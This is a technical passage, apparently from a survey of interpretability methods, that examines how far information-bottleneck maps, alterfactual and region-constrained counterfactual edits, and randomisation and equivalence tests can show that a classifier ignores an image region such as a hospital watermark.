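IBA silences locations in a feature map, but its heat map shows the result over pixels. At the layer used in VGG-16, each location draws on a 60 by 60 pixel window, and neighbouring locations are only 8 pixels apart. A 16 by 16 pixel watermark lies beneath about four locations, but unless it is near the edge of the image, 81 to 100 locations have windows that include part of it. Silencing the four directly above the watermark can leave more than 75 others that may still carry information about it.

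The pixels in the middle of a window usually matter more than those at its edge, so the problem is often less severe than these numbers suggest. Still, a zero at a location shows only that the activity there was unnecessary. Showing that the watermark's pixels were also unnecessary requires suppressing the activity at every location that receives input from them, or replacing the pixels themselves.

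Moving the noise to an earlier layer would shrink the windows but weaken the bound. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, point out that the simple distribution Q fits early layers poorly, so IBA overstates the information there and the search adds too much noise. As they moved IBA towards the first layer of VGG-16, a broom that was the main evidence for the label vanished from the map, while irrelevant areas received information. The best layer also depends on the type of network. *Pixel-Level Explanation of Multiple Instance Learning Models in Biomedical Single Cell Images* (2023), which applies IBA to classifiers that judge a group of cell images together, found that earlier layers seemed to work better.

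Zhang and colleagues propose InputIBA, which adds noise to the pixels. It first runs IBA at a deep layer, then finds a mask over the image that produces a similar distribution of activity there, and uses that mask as the starting assumption for a second search over pixels. A pixel that the final mask replaces entirely with noise cannot pass its content to any location, which brings the guarantee much closer to a claim about image regions. But the information score changes meaning. By their formula, a pixel scores zero bits whenever the first mask lets it through completely, even if the final mask also lets much of it through. The guarantee therefore covers pixels that the final mask replaces entirely with noise, not every pixel that scores zero bits.

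In transformers, the choice of layer affects which regions look unnecessary. Hong and colleagues ran IBA at several layers of the same network and got different maps for the same decision. In one image, an early layer's map highlighted a barrel, while later layers' maps highlighted parts of the wheels. No layer was consistently best. Their method, CoIBA, applies one shared λ per patch to a whole range of layers, from the fourth to the twelfth in ViT-B. It raised the score from IBA's 68.8 to 73.7 on the test that removes the lowest-ranked pixels first.

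Hong and colleagues say CoIBA guarantees that what it discards is unnecessary "in every targeted layer". This rules out patches that look unnecessary only because of the layer chosen, but attention may have copied a patch's information to other positions before the fourth layer. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) describes transformers trained with bottlenecks that limit what attention passes between patches. Such training could keep more of a region's information at its own position, but it produces a new classifier, so it cannot explain an existing one.

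Other extensions change what a score of zero means. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023) applies the method to models that match images with text, and needs no correct label. A region with a score of zero would be unnecessary for matching the image with a particular text, but the match with another text could depend on it.

### Following a cue through the layers

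Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measured how far into the network a region's influence still depends on the activity at its original position. They call the region a cue and run the classifier on the original image and on a matched image without the cue. At one layer of the original run, they replace the activity at the cue's position with the activity from the matched run, then run the remaining layers. They repeat this for each layer, replacing the activity at only one layer each time.

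Their main measure, withdrawability, compares the effect of this replacement with the effect of removing the cue from the image:

W = (original class score − score after replacement at the layer) / (original class score − score without the cue).

The class scores are logits, the network's raw outputs before it converts them into probabilities. Suppose removing a cue from the image lowers the logit by 4. If replacing the activity at the cue's original position in an early layer lowers the logit by 3.8, W is 0.95, and nearly all of the effect still depends on that position. If the same replacement at a later layer lowers it by only 0.6, W is 0.15, because most of the effect now travels through other positions.

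A separate measure, locality, is the share of the total difference between the two runs that lies at the cue's position. Wang and Lu call a cue "locked in" once W stays at or below 0.20 for three consecutive tested layers. They place the start of lock-in on a scale from 0 (the earliest tested layer) to 1 (the last).

They used two datasets with planted shortcuts. Waterbirds shows birds on land or water backgrounds, and the background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training images. UrbanCars shows cars with a background and an extra object, each of which matches the type of car 95% of the time. In Waterbirds, "removing" the cue meant swapping the background for one of the opposite type.

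| Dataset and network | Locality fell before lock-in | Cue became locked in | Median start of lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 84.7% | 90.8% | 0.61 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | 88.5% | 93.1% | 0.57 |
| UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 86.2% | 0.66 |
| UrbanCars, ViT-B/16 | 82.9% | 89.4% | 0.62 |

For IBA, this means that a zero score can be correct for a location in the feature map but misleading about the corresponding image region. Suppose a bottleneck at a late layer replaces the features at every background location in a Waterbirds image with noise. If the features at the bird's locations already carry information about the background, the class score may stay high because of the background, even though the map marks the background as unnecessary.

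How often this happens depends on the layer. The layer that Schulz and colleagues chose in ResNet-50 is at about 0.44 on Wang and Lu's scale, earlier than the median start of lock-in. At that depth, the original position usually still controls some of the cue's effect. Hong and colleagues applied IBA to the sixth layer of their transformers, at about 0.50. By that depth in ViT-B/16, roughly a quarter of the Waterbirds cues that eventually lock in had already done so. Even before lock-in, a large part of the effect may have moved elsewhere, since W can fall far before reaching 0.20.

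Some lock-in in ViT-B/16 follows from its architecture. A standard ViT-B/16 computes its prediction from a "class token" that collects information from all the patches. Wang and Lu never replace that token, so replacing the patches after the last layer cannot change the prediction. Lock-in typically begins well before the last layer, however, and that result is informative. ResNet-50 has no class token, so its results are better evidence that influence spreads between image positions.

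Part of the effect could also arise because the windows of locations just outside the cue include some of its pixels. When Wang and Lu enlarged the replaced area to test this, lock-in started later but did not disappear. They also tried correcting the classifier with a separately trained module that reconstructs the cue-free activity, and it worked best before lock-in in 83.4% to 91.0% of cases.

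Wang and Lu define lock-in narrowly, to mean that intervening at the cue's original position no longer controls its influence. Other interventions might still remove that influence. Wang and Lu also kept only cues whose removal lowered the logit by at least 0.5, and many of these cues were entire backgrounds. The percentages therefore describe large, influential regions. For a small hospital watermark, lock-in could happen earlier, later or not at all.

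## Changing a region as much as possible without changing the prediction

At best, IBA's noise shows that a classifier does not need a region's information. Alterfactual explanations are meant to show something stronger, that a feature has no effect on the decision whatever its value. *Alterfactual Explanations* (Mertes, Karle and colleagues, 2022) proposed the concept, and Mertes and colleagues implemented it for images in 2024. The software edits an image as much as it can without changing the classifier's output, and the user treats whatever changed as irrelevant.

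### "No matter what"

For an input x, the alterfactual is the input a that maximises the distance d(x, a) under two conditions:

M(a) = M(x) and d(a, B) = d(x, B).

M is the predicted class and B is the decision boundary. The definition differs from those of two older kinds of explanation, which Mertes and colleagues illustrate with a refused loan:

| Explanation | What it changes | Loan example |
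|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | as little as possible, until the decision changes | With more money, you would get the loan. |
| Semifactual | relevant features, towards the boundary but not across it | Even with somewhat more money, you would still be refused. |
| Alterfactual | irrelevant features, as much as possible | No matter what your gender is, you would be refused. |

A semifactual shows only that one particular change is not enough to alter the prediction. "No matter what" is a claim about every value, and the imaginary forgery detector from a 2022 user study by Mertes and colleagues shows how hard it is to support. The detector calls a document forged if it has 50 words or fewer, or if it has 51 to 150 words and the parchment is light or medium in colour. It calls all other documents authentic, and the year of creation never affects the result.

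In one example, a document has 40 words on dark parchment and dates from 150 BC. The alterfactual keeps the word count but changes the parchment to light and the year to 200 AD. Colour has no influence here because the detector classifies every 40-word document as forged. In a 100-word document, however, switching from light to dark parchment changes the prediction.

For a document of 100 words on medium parchment, changing the colour to light keeps the prediction, and changing it to dark reverses it. A search that checks only the prediction will choose light. The explanation will then show a colour change that made no difference, but it won't show that changing the colour to dark would have reversed the prediction.

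### The generator

The 2024 version uses a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns an image and some random noise into an edited image, and the discriminator learns to tell edited images from real ones. Training minimises the sum of four terms:

- The adversarial term penalises edits that the discriminator recognises as fake. The discriminator also receives the class that the classifier gave the original, so the edited image has to look like a member of that class.
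- The classification term penalises any difference between the classifier's output for the edited image and its output for the original.
- The similarity term penalises resemblance to the original. It uses SSIM (the structural similarity index), on which 1 means identical.
- The feature relevance term penalises any change in the distance to the decision boundary.

The boundary of a neural network is hard to calculate, so the last term uses a substitute. Mertes and colleagues train a support vector machine, a simpler classifier with a flat boundary, to reproduce the network's decisions from the activity in its second-to-last layer. They then measure the distance to that boundary. Since the network's last layer is also linear, this distance should be roughly proportional to the gap between the two class scores before the network converts them into probabilities. In effect, the term penalizes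 changes in the score, which is stricter than requiring the same label, but it still doesn't test any individual feature. Mertes and colleagues concede that an unchanged distance doesn't guarantee that only irrelevant features changed, though they found it a good indicator in their experiments.

The same design produces counterfactuals if one reverses the classification and similarity terms and drops the feature relevance term.

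### Boots, sneakers and face masks

The main experiment used grey-scale pictures of ankle boots and sneakers from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. The classifier was a small network with an accuracy of 96.7%. The predicted class stayed the same for 96.20% of the alterfactuals, with an average SSIM of 0.32, and changed for 87.70% of the counterfactuals, with an average SSIM of 0.90. The alterfactuals changed features such as the shoe's colour or the width of the boot's shaft, while the counterfactuals added or removed the shaft.

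Mertes and colleagues also tried three other sets of images, this time without the feature relevance term, so that the method would not need access to the network's inner layers:

| Images | Feature relevance term | Kept the class | Average SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boots and sneakers | yes | 96.20% | 0.32 |
| Handwritten 3s and 8s | no | 95.92% | 0.425 |
| Faces with masks, colour | no | 84.27% | 0.091 |
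| Faces with masks, grey-scale | no | 48.89% | 0.002 |

They acknowledge that without this term nothing specifically forces the edits to stay within irrelevant features. In the last row, the classifier had to decide whether people were wearing their face masks correctly. The edits in the grey-scale examples changed everything except the mask, which Mertes and colleagues take as a sign that everything else is irrelevant. Yet 51.11% of the grey-scale edits changed the class, about as many as random labelling would. If the mask stayed the same in those images, something outside it must have changed the label.

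### What people learned from alterfactuals

In their 2024 user study, Mertes and colleagues recruited 131 people aged 18 to 29 at a university and randomly assigned them to four groups. The control group saw only the original pictures of shoes. The other groups also saw alterfactuals, counterfactuals or both. Participants predicted the classifier's label for eight pictures, half of which it had misclassified, and learned the answer after each one. They then rated how far four features influenced the classifier: the presence of a shaft, a raised heel, the width of the shaft, and the colour and pattern of the surface. Those who had seen explanations also rated their satisfaction with them.

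Both groups that saw alterfactuals predicted the labels significantly better than the two groups that did not. Compared with the control group, which saw no explanation, the effect size (the difference in means divided by the standard deviation) was 0.79 for alterfactuals alone and 0.97 for both kinds of explanation together. Compared with the counterfactual group, it was 0.51 and 0.69. The counterfactual group did not predict the labels significantly better than the control group. The groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction or in how well they judged which features mattered.

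Alterfactuals therefore had no measurable effect on participants' understanding of irrelevant features, which they are mainly meant to improve. Participants may have made better predictions simply because training pushes each alterfactual to look like the class that the classifier assigned. If a misclassified boot turned into something more like a sneaker, they could see the classifier's answer in the picture.

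The correct answers about the features are also uncertain. Mertes and colleagues based them on their experience of training the classifier and on LIME and SHAP maps, and say they have no definitive proof. The judgement that surface colour is irrelevant is therefore based partly on attribution scores, which cannot establish irrelevance.

The forgery detector avoids this problem because its rules are known. Mertes and colleagues tested it with 113 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and the results were reversed. People who saw alterfactuals judged the features' relevance significantly better than every other group, mainly because they understood the parchment colour better, but they did not predict the verdicts significantly better.

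However, people who never opened an explanation were moved to the no-explanation group, so the groups were no longer fully random. The reported statistics imply that only 45 of the 113 people remained in the three explanation groups. People who open explanations may be more careful, which could account for part of the advantage over the no-explanation group, but not the advantage over people who opened counterfactuals.

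### From one harmless edit to every edit

A successful alterfactual shows that f(v, s) = f(r, s) for one content v, within the search's tolerance. This is the weakest of the four claims about influence, and a larger edit doesn't make it stronger. Suppose a classifier reacts to a marker only if it is mid-grey. Changing the marker from black to white makes the largest possible change in brightness without changing the score, but a smaller change to mid-grey would alter it.

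The way the search chooses v weakens the evidence further. If an auditor draws a content at random and the output stays the same, that is at least slight evidence that most contents leave the output unchanged, because the auditor could have drawn one that changed it. An alterfactual search is designed to avoid contents that change the output, so if 99 out of 100 possible contents changed the label, a good search would return the one that didn't.

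Edits to several regions can also cancel. Let the score be 2p + q, where p and q are the brightness of two regions on a scale from 0 to 1:

| p | q | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (original) | 0.8 (original) | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 (original) | 2.0 |
| 0.2 (original) | 0 | 0.4 |

The edit in the second row changes both regions considerably but keeps the label, the score and the distance to the boundary. It would meet every condition in the definition, yet making the change in only one of the regions shifts the score by 0.8. Mertes and colleagues describe an alterfactual as moving parallel to the decision boundary. Unless the boundary is parallel to the axis of one of the features, such a move changes features that affect the prediction.

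The auditor can easily check for cancellation by applying the edit to each region separately, leaving the rest of the image unchanged, and running the classifier once per region. This would reveal the effects in the example, but it would still test only one edit to each region.

### The same search in text

*NoMatterXAI* (Nguyen, Michels and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to text classifiers. It removes each word in turn and ranks the words by how much the probability of the predicted class falls. Starting with the least important word, it replaces each one with an opposite, such as "democrats" for "republicans", taken from ChatGPT or from ConceptNet, a database of relations between words. It keeps the replacement if the label stays the same, the probability changes by at most 0.05 and the text remains similar enough to the original. Fixing the tolerance in advance is a strength of this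 design.

Nguyen and colleagues' main measure of success is fidelity, the share of texts for which the software finds an alterfactual. Across four datasets and three classifiers, it ranged from about 68% to 95%. A text counts if replacing even one word with an opposite leaves the prediction unchanged. On a collection of online comments averaging 43 words or word pieces, fidelity with ConceptNet was about 90% for two of the classifiers. This doesn't show that the other words in those comments lack influence, or that a different replacement for the replaced word would also have left the prediction unchanged.

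High fidelity therefore isn't evidence that the classifier ignores much of the text. A baseline that only deletes the least important words had even higher fidelity, between 96% and almost 100%, but produced much less natural texts.

Fidelity becomes more informative when the user chooses the words beforehand. Nguyen and colleagues restricted the replacements to words that indicate gender, so that every failure counted as a sign of bias. Fidelity then correlated strongly and negatively (−0.7 or stronger) with a separate measure of gender bias. They also asked 149 people, of whom 120 gave usable answers, which of two classifiers was less biased. Participants did better than chance for all three pairs of classifiers. But each explanation included the percentage of decisions that stayed the same after the gender words were changed, so participants largely had to compare two percentages.

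### Searching one region for a change that matters

An auditor who suspects a watermark can likewise choose the region in advance, and can also have the software search for content that changes the prediction rather than content that preserves it. Finding one such example refutes the claim that the region has no influence in this context.

Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, developed such a search because ordinary counterfactual editors change too much at once. In one example, an editor turned a jay into a bulbul, another kind of bird, by altering the head, the feathers, the branch and the copyright caption, so nobody could tell which of these changes the classifier had responded to. Their method generates realistic images that the classifier must assign to a chosen target class, and every pixel outside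 the region must keep its original value.

The software mixes noise into the region and removes it in 100 steps. At each step, an in-filling network estimates the finished picture. The software then calculates which changes to the region would raise the probability of the target class and nudges the region that way. Sobieski and colleagues use an in-filling network trained on the same photographs as the classifier. A network trained on billions of other images might insert things that were not in the classifier's training data, which would make a changed label hard to interpret.

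They tested the method on a ResNet-50 with three pairs of similar animals, and counted how often the label changed to the other animal of the pair:

| Region open to editing | Zebra and sorrel horse | Cheetah and cougar | Egyptian and Persian cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the image with the highest integrated gradients scores | 94.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% of the image with the highest integrated gradients scores | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
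| The whole animal | 98.9% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Randomly assigned shape, 10–20% of the image | 87.6% | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| Randomly assigned shape, 20–30% of the image | 92.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

The last two rows are the most relevant to claims of no influence. The researchers took the shapes from a standard set and matched them to the photographs at random. The software could change the label by editing only the area under the shape in at least 87.6% of cases. However, the target class was always an animal similar to the one in the photograph, and many of the shapes probably covered part of that animal. Changing the label by editing only a small watermark in a corner would be harder. Some edits may also work through faint patterns that people don't notice. The realism scores compare whole collections of images, so they cannot rule this out in a particular picture.

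Attribution methods differed in how well their scores predicted where an edit could succeed. On the zebra and horse pictures, Sobieski and colleagues let the software edit the 20% of the image that each of 11 attribution methods ranked highest. For eight of the methods, including integrated gradients, the label changed in 93.6% to 98.4% of cases. The rate was lower for LIME (88.4%), Grad-CAM (87.1%) and occlusion (86.0%). With the same search settings, editing the randomly assigned shapes, which covered 10–20% of the image, changed the label in 87.6% of cases. The comparison is rough because the regions differ in size and shape, but it gives no reason to think that editing a region with a low occlusion score will fail. Even for the eight better methods, success in high-scoring regions doesn't show that edits to low-scoring ones would fail.

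The search can also reveal a region's influence where a grey patch would probably show none. In a photograph of two cucumbers, turning just one into a zucchini changed the label to "zucchini". If a grey patch had covered that cucumber instead, the other one might well have preserved the original label. In a photograph of a cat, giving tiger colouring to either the paws or the snout was enough to change the label to "tiger".

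### Edits built from other patients' scans

Generative editors have a drawback for audits, since a second network that is hard to inspect helps to decide which edits the classifier sees. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, avoid this by taking pixel values from real scans. Their algorithm starts with an image that the classifier calls healthy and proceeds as follows:

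1. It finds the most similar image that the classifier calls diseased, and looks up the pixels that ReX identified as the explanation for that label.
2. It makes a sorted list of those pixels' values.
3. It places a small rectangle on the healthy image, at a location that the user can choose.
4. It shifts each pixel in the rectangle towards the nearest value on the list, and runs the classifier after each shift.
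5. If the label hasn't changed when the image reaches a set distance from the original, it tries a larger rectangle.
6. If no rectangle works, it returns nothing.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on 560 brain scans and 277 images of skin lesions. The version that used complete explanations (sets of pixels both sufficient and necessary for the label) changed the label of 85% of the brain scans within a distance of 0.25 on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. It changed the label of 67% of the skin images within a distance of 0.48. Generative methods changed the label of more skin images at larger distance limits, but they altered much more of the picture.

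The chosen location may still have influenced the classification in the other 33% of skin images. Kelly and colleagues point out that a large enough change can always alter the classification, and that their method depends on how varied the reference images are. The edits are also limited because pixels that start with the same value move towards the same new value. A rectangle placed on a uniformly black corner therefore stays uniform, so the algorithm could never add another hospital's marker there, even if the classifier responded strongly to one.

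### What a failed search is worth

A failed search for content that changes the prediction is better evidence that a region has no influence than a successful alterfactual, because the search was designed to find a counterexample. How much better depends on whether the search would have found such content if it existed.

The in-filling method affects the result even when the region stays the same. Sobieski and colleagues combined their search with other in-filling methods, including MCG and DDRM. On the zebra and horse pictures, MCG failed in 4.0% of cases and DDRM in 0.4%. They ran the two on different numbers of images, but the gap suggests that most of MCG's failures were due to the method and not to regions without influence. An in-filling network trained on one hospital's X-rays could similarly fail to find an influential marker because its training images include none from other hospitals.

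The search settings can also rule out some contents for the region. In the main experiments, Sobieski and colleagues started the search from a mixture of noise and the original region, which keeps the edits subtle but makes very different contents harder to reach. Someone testing for no influence should also start from pure noise, and repeat the search with different noise. If the search fails to change the prediction from zebra to horse, a different edit to the same region might still change it to another class. The score may also have changed a lot without changing the label, so it helps to record the largest change in score during the search and compare it with the tolerance.

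Some editors automatically select where to make changes. *MaskDiME* (2026) uses the classifier's gradients to confine edits to areas that seem decisive, so if it leaves a watermark unchanged, the watermark has not been tested. *CLEAR* (2026), which is unrelated to CLEAR Image, also concentrates edits in an editable area and preserves the rest. Editors that follow written instructions need an additional check because they can alter parts of the image that they should preserve. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) accepts an edited image only if it has changed enough inside the intended area and very little outside it. Without the first requirement, a failed search might only mean that the editor changed nothing.

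As with attribution scores, an auditor can estimate how often a search misses by running it on networks known to respond to a similar watermark. If the auditor starts with a 50% probability that the watermark has influence in this image, and the search finds an effective edit in 95% of the known cases, a failed search lowers that probability to about 5%. If the search succeeds in only 60% of the known cases, a failure lowers it to about 29%. These figures hold only if the known cases resemble the one under audit, and with any success rate below 100%, a failed search does not prove that no effective edit exists.

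Even a perfect search would cover only one context. In the earlier example, where a mark in either A or B is enough, the search would correctly find that no change to A affects the prediction while B is marked, although A's content matters once B is blank.

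## Statistical tests on sampled replacements

An auditor can draw replacements for the region at random from a known source, run the classifier on each one, and use elementary statistics to bound how often content from that source changes the output. A failed search for content that changes the output doesn't show how common such content is. Researchers have mostly used sampled replacements to show that a region does matter, and a negative result from such a test is easy to misread.

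### The randomisation test for one region

Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, introduced the Interpretability Randomization Test. For one region, it works as follows:

1. The software records the classifier's score for the original image.
2. It draws a replacement from a model of what the region could contain given its context, such as an in-filling network.
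3. It runs the classifier on the altered image, and repeats the process for K separate draws.
4. It calculates p = (1 + number of replacements that score at least as high as the original) / (K + 1).

If two of 99 replacements score at least as high as the original, p is 3/100 = 0.03. If the original content were another draw from the same source as the replacements, its score would be equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so p would be 0.03 or less at most 3% of the time. A small p-value is therefore evidence that the original content raises the score more than content from that source usually does.

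The null hypothesis here is that the original content scores no higher than a typical replacement. Statisticians would more often test whether the output is independent of the region's content, given the context. Burns and colleagues point out that independence is an unsuitable null hypothesis for a neural network. The output is a fixed function of all the pixels, so changing any of them alters it numerically, if only in a late decimal place. Rejecting independence is therefore uninformative, because it is already known to be false.

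Their own null hypothesis avoids this problem, but it has no tolerance for small differences in score. Suppose the original scores 0.9500 and all 99 replacements score between 0.9498 and 0.9499. The p-value is 0.01, the lowest possible with 99 draws, although replacing the region changes the score by at most 0.0002.

### Patches in 50 photographs

Drawing thousands of in-fills per region takes too long for large collections of images, so Burns and colleagues also propose a test that needs only one. For each region, the software subtracts the score with the in-fill from the original score. If a region's original content is no different from a random draw, the difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative differences therefore indicates how many of the large positive ones arose by chance. The software selects all regions whose difference is at least z,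 where z is the lowest threshold that satisfies

(1 + number of differences at or below −z) / (number of differences at or above z) ≤ α.

Here α is the intended limit on the false discovery rate, the average share of selected regions that the test selected wrongly.

They applied this test to Inception v3, a standard image classifier, with α set to 0.2. The images were 50 ImageNet photographs, with boxes around objects, parts of objects and pieces of background. The test selected 72 of 222 boxes drawn by hand (32%) and 50 of 169 boxes drawn by an object detector (30%).

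The 150 hand-drawn boxes that the test did not select may still include influential ones. With 72 selections, the formula allows up to 13 boxes whose in-fill raised the score by at least the threshold. The test uses the number of these boxes to estimate how many selections are due to chance, although filling in each one changed the output considerably.

Even for the selected boxes, the guarantee is weak. It requires the differences to be independent, which is doubtful for boxes that share a photograph. Without independence within a photograph, Burns and colleagues prove a limit of α times the largest number of boxes in any photograph. The hand-drawn boxes averaged 4.4 per photograph, so at least one photograph had five or more, and the limit reaches 100%. In simulations, though, the actual rate stayed close to or below α.

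The in-fills also affected the results. In a picture of an airship, replacing the airship lowered the class probability from 0.970 to 0.052. Replacing an arbitrary piece of sky lowered it to 0.811. The test selected the sky too, because the in-fill there was unrealistic. When the researchers moved the detector's boxes by one pixel diagonally, the selections overlapped by 0.749 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical. For two selections of equal size, about 14% of the boxes in each would be missing from the other.

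In a photograph of two impala, the test selected only the animal on the right, while LIME selected only the one on the left. Replacing the left impala barely lowered the probability, and Burns and colleagues suggest that LIME had picked out a feature the model did not use. But they based this on one in-fill, with the right impala still visible. The left impala could still affect the probability once the right one is gone, and replacing both would show whether it does.

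### Testing a region in several contexts

*SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) extends the randomisation test to cases where other regions are missing. The user chooses a set C of other regions to leave unchanged, and the software samples the content of everything else. It then compares the classifier's scores with and without the original content of the region under test. If C contains all the other regions, this is the test of Burns and colleagues.

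A region's SHAP value is a weighted average of such comparisons over all possible sets C, so each term in the SHAP sum has a matching test. Teneggi and colleagues prove that if the region raises the score by γ on average in one context, the expected p-value is at most about 1 − γ when the number of draws is large. At a significance level of 5%, one can expect to reject the null hypothesis if γ exceeds 0.95, but not if γ is below −0.22. Values in between don't show whether to expect a rejection. For the SHAP value φ, the matching limit on the p-value is 2(1 − φ), which falls to 5% only when φ reaches 0.975.

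They illustrate this with a classifier that looks for trophozoites, an infectious type of cell, in images of blood smears. They split each image into quadrants, which gives eight contexts per quadrant. When one quadrant contained infected cells, it had a SHAP value of about 1, and all eight tests rejected the null hypothesis. When two quadrants contained infected cells, each had a SHAP value of about 0.5, and only the four tests in which the other infected quadrant was masked rejected the null hypothesis. The limit on the overall p-value was then 2(1 − 0.5) = 1, so the SHAP value could not show that the quadrant mattered in any context, even though the tests had shown that it mattered in four.

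Burns and colleagues' test keeps every other quadrant visible, so it would have missed both infected quadrants. Running all eight tests finds them, but the number of contexts doubles with each extra region. The experiment also masked the quadrants with a fixed average of the training images instead of sampled contents, so every draw produced the same image and the results cover only that replacement.

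SHAP-XRT is one-sided, like the basic test, so it detects only increases in the model's score. A region with a SHAP value near −1 lowers the score by nearly the full range of 0 to 1, but the test cannot reject the null hypothesis for it. Teneggi and colleagues mistakenly conclude from this that such a region does not contribute to the model's response in any context. As they note elsewhere, running the test on 1 minus the score detects decreases.

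### What a large p-value leaves open

Even with testing in both directions, a large p-value is not evidence that the region has no influence. Effects in opposite directions can offset each other in a p-value, as they can in an average. If the original scores 0.5, and 49 of 99 replacements score 0.9 and the other 50 score 0.1, p is 0.5, although every replacement changed the score. The large p-value indicates only that the original content's effect on the score is typical of content from the replacement source.

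A test can also miss an effect because it has too little data. With nine draws, the p-value cannot fall below 0.1, so the test cannot reject at the 5% level. Testing more regions makes this worse because it requires a stricter threshold. Burns and colleagues ran their test on simulated data with 100 draws per feature. If they corrected for the 100 features of each input separately, their procedure had to select either no features or at least five, because no single p-value could be low enough on its own.

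In their simulations, the one-sided test found 98% of the features that mattered when the features were independent and the model was a neural network, but none when the features were correlated and the model responded only to certain pairs of large values. In the second setting, concluding that unselected features had no influence would have been wrong for every influential feature.

More data doesn't solve the problem, because the p-value then responds to ever smaller effects. SHAP-XRT lets the user average the score over many sampled images before comparing. Teneggi and colleagues show that as the number of images grows without limit, the p-value falls to its minimum whenever the region raises the average score at all, so an average effect of one millionth would get the same p-value as one of 0.9.

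### A limit on how often the output changes

An auditor who wants to show that a region does not matter can fix a tolerance and count how many replacements exceed it. Let q be the share of the source's contents that change the output by more than the tolerance in this context. The probability that n independent draws all stay within the tolerance is (1 − q)^n. If none of them exceeds it, the 95% upper limit on q is the value at which this probability equals 0.05:

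q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Independent draws, all within the tolerance | Upper limit on q, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

For example, if 300 randomly drawn grey-scale patterns are each pasted over a watermark and none moves the pneumonia score by more than 0.01, the upper limit on q is below 1%. If exactly one pattern moves the score by more than 0.01, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

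The number of draws needed does not depend on the size of the region. Three hundred draws are enough for ten pixels or 10,000, because the limit covers only how often the chosen source produces content that matters. Bilodeau and colleagues' guarantee for repeated queries required far more runs for larger regions, because it covered the worst case over all contents in a range.

The calculation assumes that the draws are independent and that the auditor reports every run. If q is 1%, a run of 300 draws has a 4.9% chance of containing no excess. An auditor who discarded failed runs and started again would have a 63% chance of getting at least one clean run in 20 attempts. Testing several regions requires more draws. To have 95% confidence that the 1% limit holds for all 20 regions, the auditor can require 99.75% confidence for each, which takes 597 clean draws per region.

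The main weakness of these tests is that they can miss a rare replacement that changes the prediction. Suppose an in-filling network produces another hospital's marker once in 10,000 draws, and that the marker reverses the diagnosis. A test with 300 draws would miss it 97% of the time, and one with 3,000 draws would miss it 74% of the time. The limit of 0.1% would still be correct, since 1 in 10,000 is only 0.01%. If the network never produces the marker, no number of draws will reveal its effect.

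An auditor can reduce this risk by sampling replacements from in-fills, noise and real markers collected from other hospitals, though each source has its own limits. A claim about every possible replacement requires a proof about the network, which sampling cannot provide.

Like a failed search, the limit applies to only one context, so redundant evidence elsewhere in the image can still hide the region's influence. To cover more contexts, the auditor could draw 3,000 radiographs at random and replace the watermark once in each. If the output never changed, this would put an upper limit on the share of radiograph-replacement pairs in which it does. The auditor would still learn little about any one radiograph, and the sample could miss contexts in which the watermark matters if they are as rare as a decisive marker.

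### Equivalence tests

Medical researchers use equivalence tests to show that two treatments differ by less than a margin fixed in advance. Unlike in the usual test, the null hypothesis is that the difference is at least as large as the margin. Rejecting it therefore supports the claim of no relevant difference, and a study with too little data fails to support that claim.

The check on 300 draws already has this form. Its null hypothesis is that at least 1% of the source's contents exceed the tolerance. If that were true, the probability that none of the 300 draws exceeds it would be at most 0.99^300, or 0.049, so finding none rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

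The more common version tests an average. Suppose that 300 replacements change the score by 0.002 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and that the tolerance is 0.01. The 90% confidence interval for the average change runs from 0.0001 to 0.0039. It lies entirely between −0.01 and 0.01, so the test establishes equivalence at the 5% level. Compare this with the usual test, whose null hypothesis is an average change of exactly zero:

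| Replacements | 90% interval for the average change | Usual test of "no change" | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.0001 to 0.0039 | p = 0.08, not significant | within the tolerance |
| 3,000 | 0.0014 to 0.0026 | p below 0.0000001 | within the tolerance |

With more draws, the result of the usual test changes from "not significant" to highly significant, although the effect is the same size. The result of the equivalence test is the same in both cases, but the interval is narrower with more draws.

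But testing the average change supports a weaker claim than counting the replacements that exceed the tolerance. If the changes in this example follow a normal distribution, about 62% of the replacements change the score by more than 0.01, but in both directions, so they largely cancel in the average. To claim that the region has no influence in this context, one should therefore test the share of replacements that exceed the tolerance.

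### The model null and the data null

Two null hypotheses are easy to confuse. The model null is that the region does not affect this classifier's output. The data null is that the region adds no information about the true label to what the context already provides. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives an example in which the two differ. Two features and the label always have the same value, and a model that outputs the average of the features predicts the label perfectly. The model null is false for each feature because changing that feature alone changes the average, but the data null is true because the other feature already determines the label.

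Neither feature adds any information once the other is known, so the data null is true for both. But the model null is false for both. For example, moving the first feature from 0 to 2 while the second stays at 0 raises the model's output from 0 to 1.

Conversely, the output of a classifier for enlarged hearts might not depend on pacemakers at all, even though patients with pacemakers are more likely to have the condition. The model null would then be true and the data null might be false. An auditor who wants to know whether a classifier relies on a watermark needs to test the model null, but much of the statistical literature tests the data null. For example, the conditional randomisation test, which Teneggi and colleagues adapted for SHAP-XRT, redraws a feature's values across a dataset and checks whether the true labels fit the original values better than the redrawn ones.

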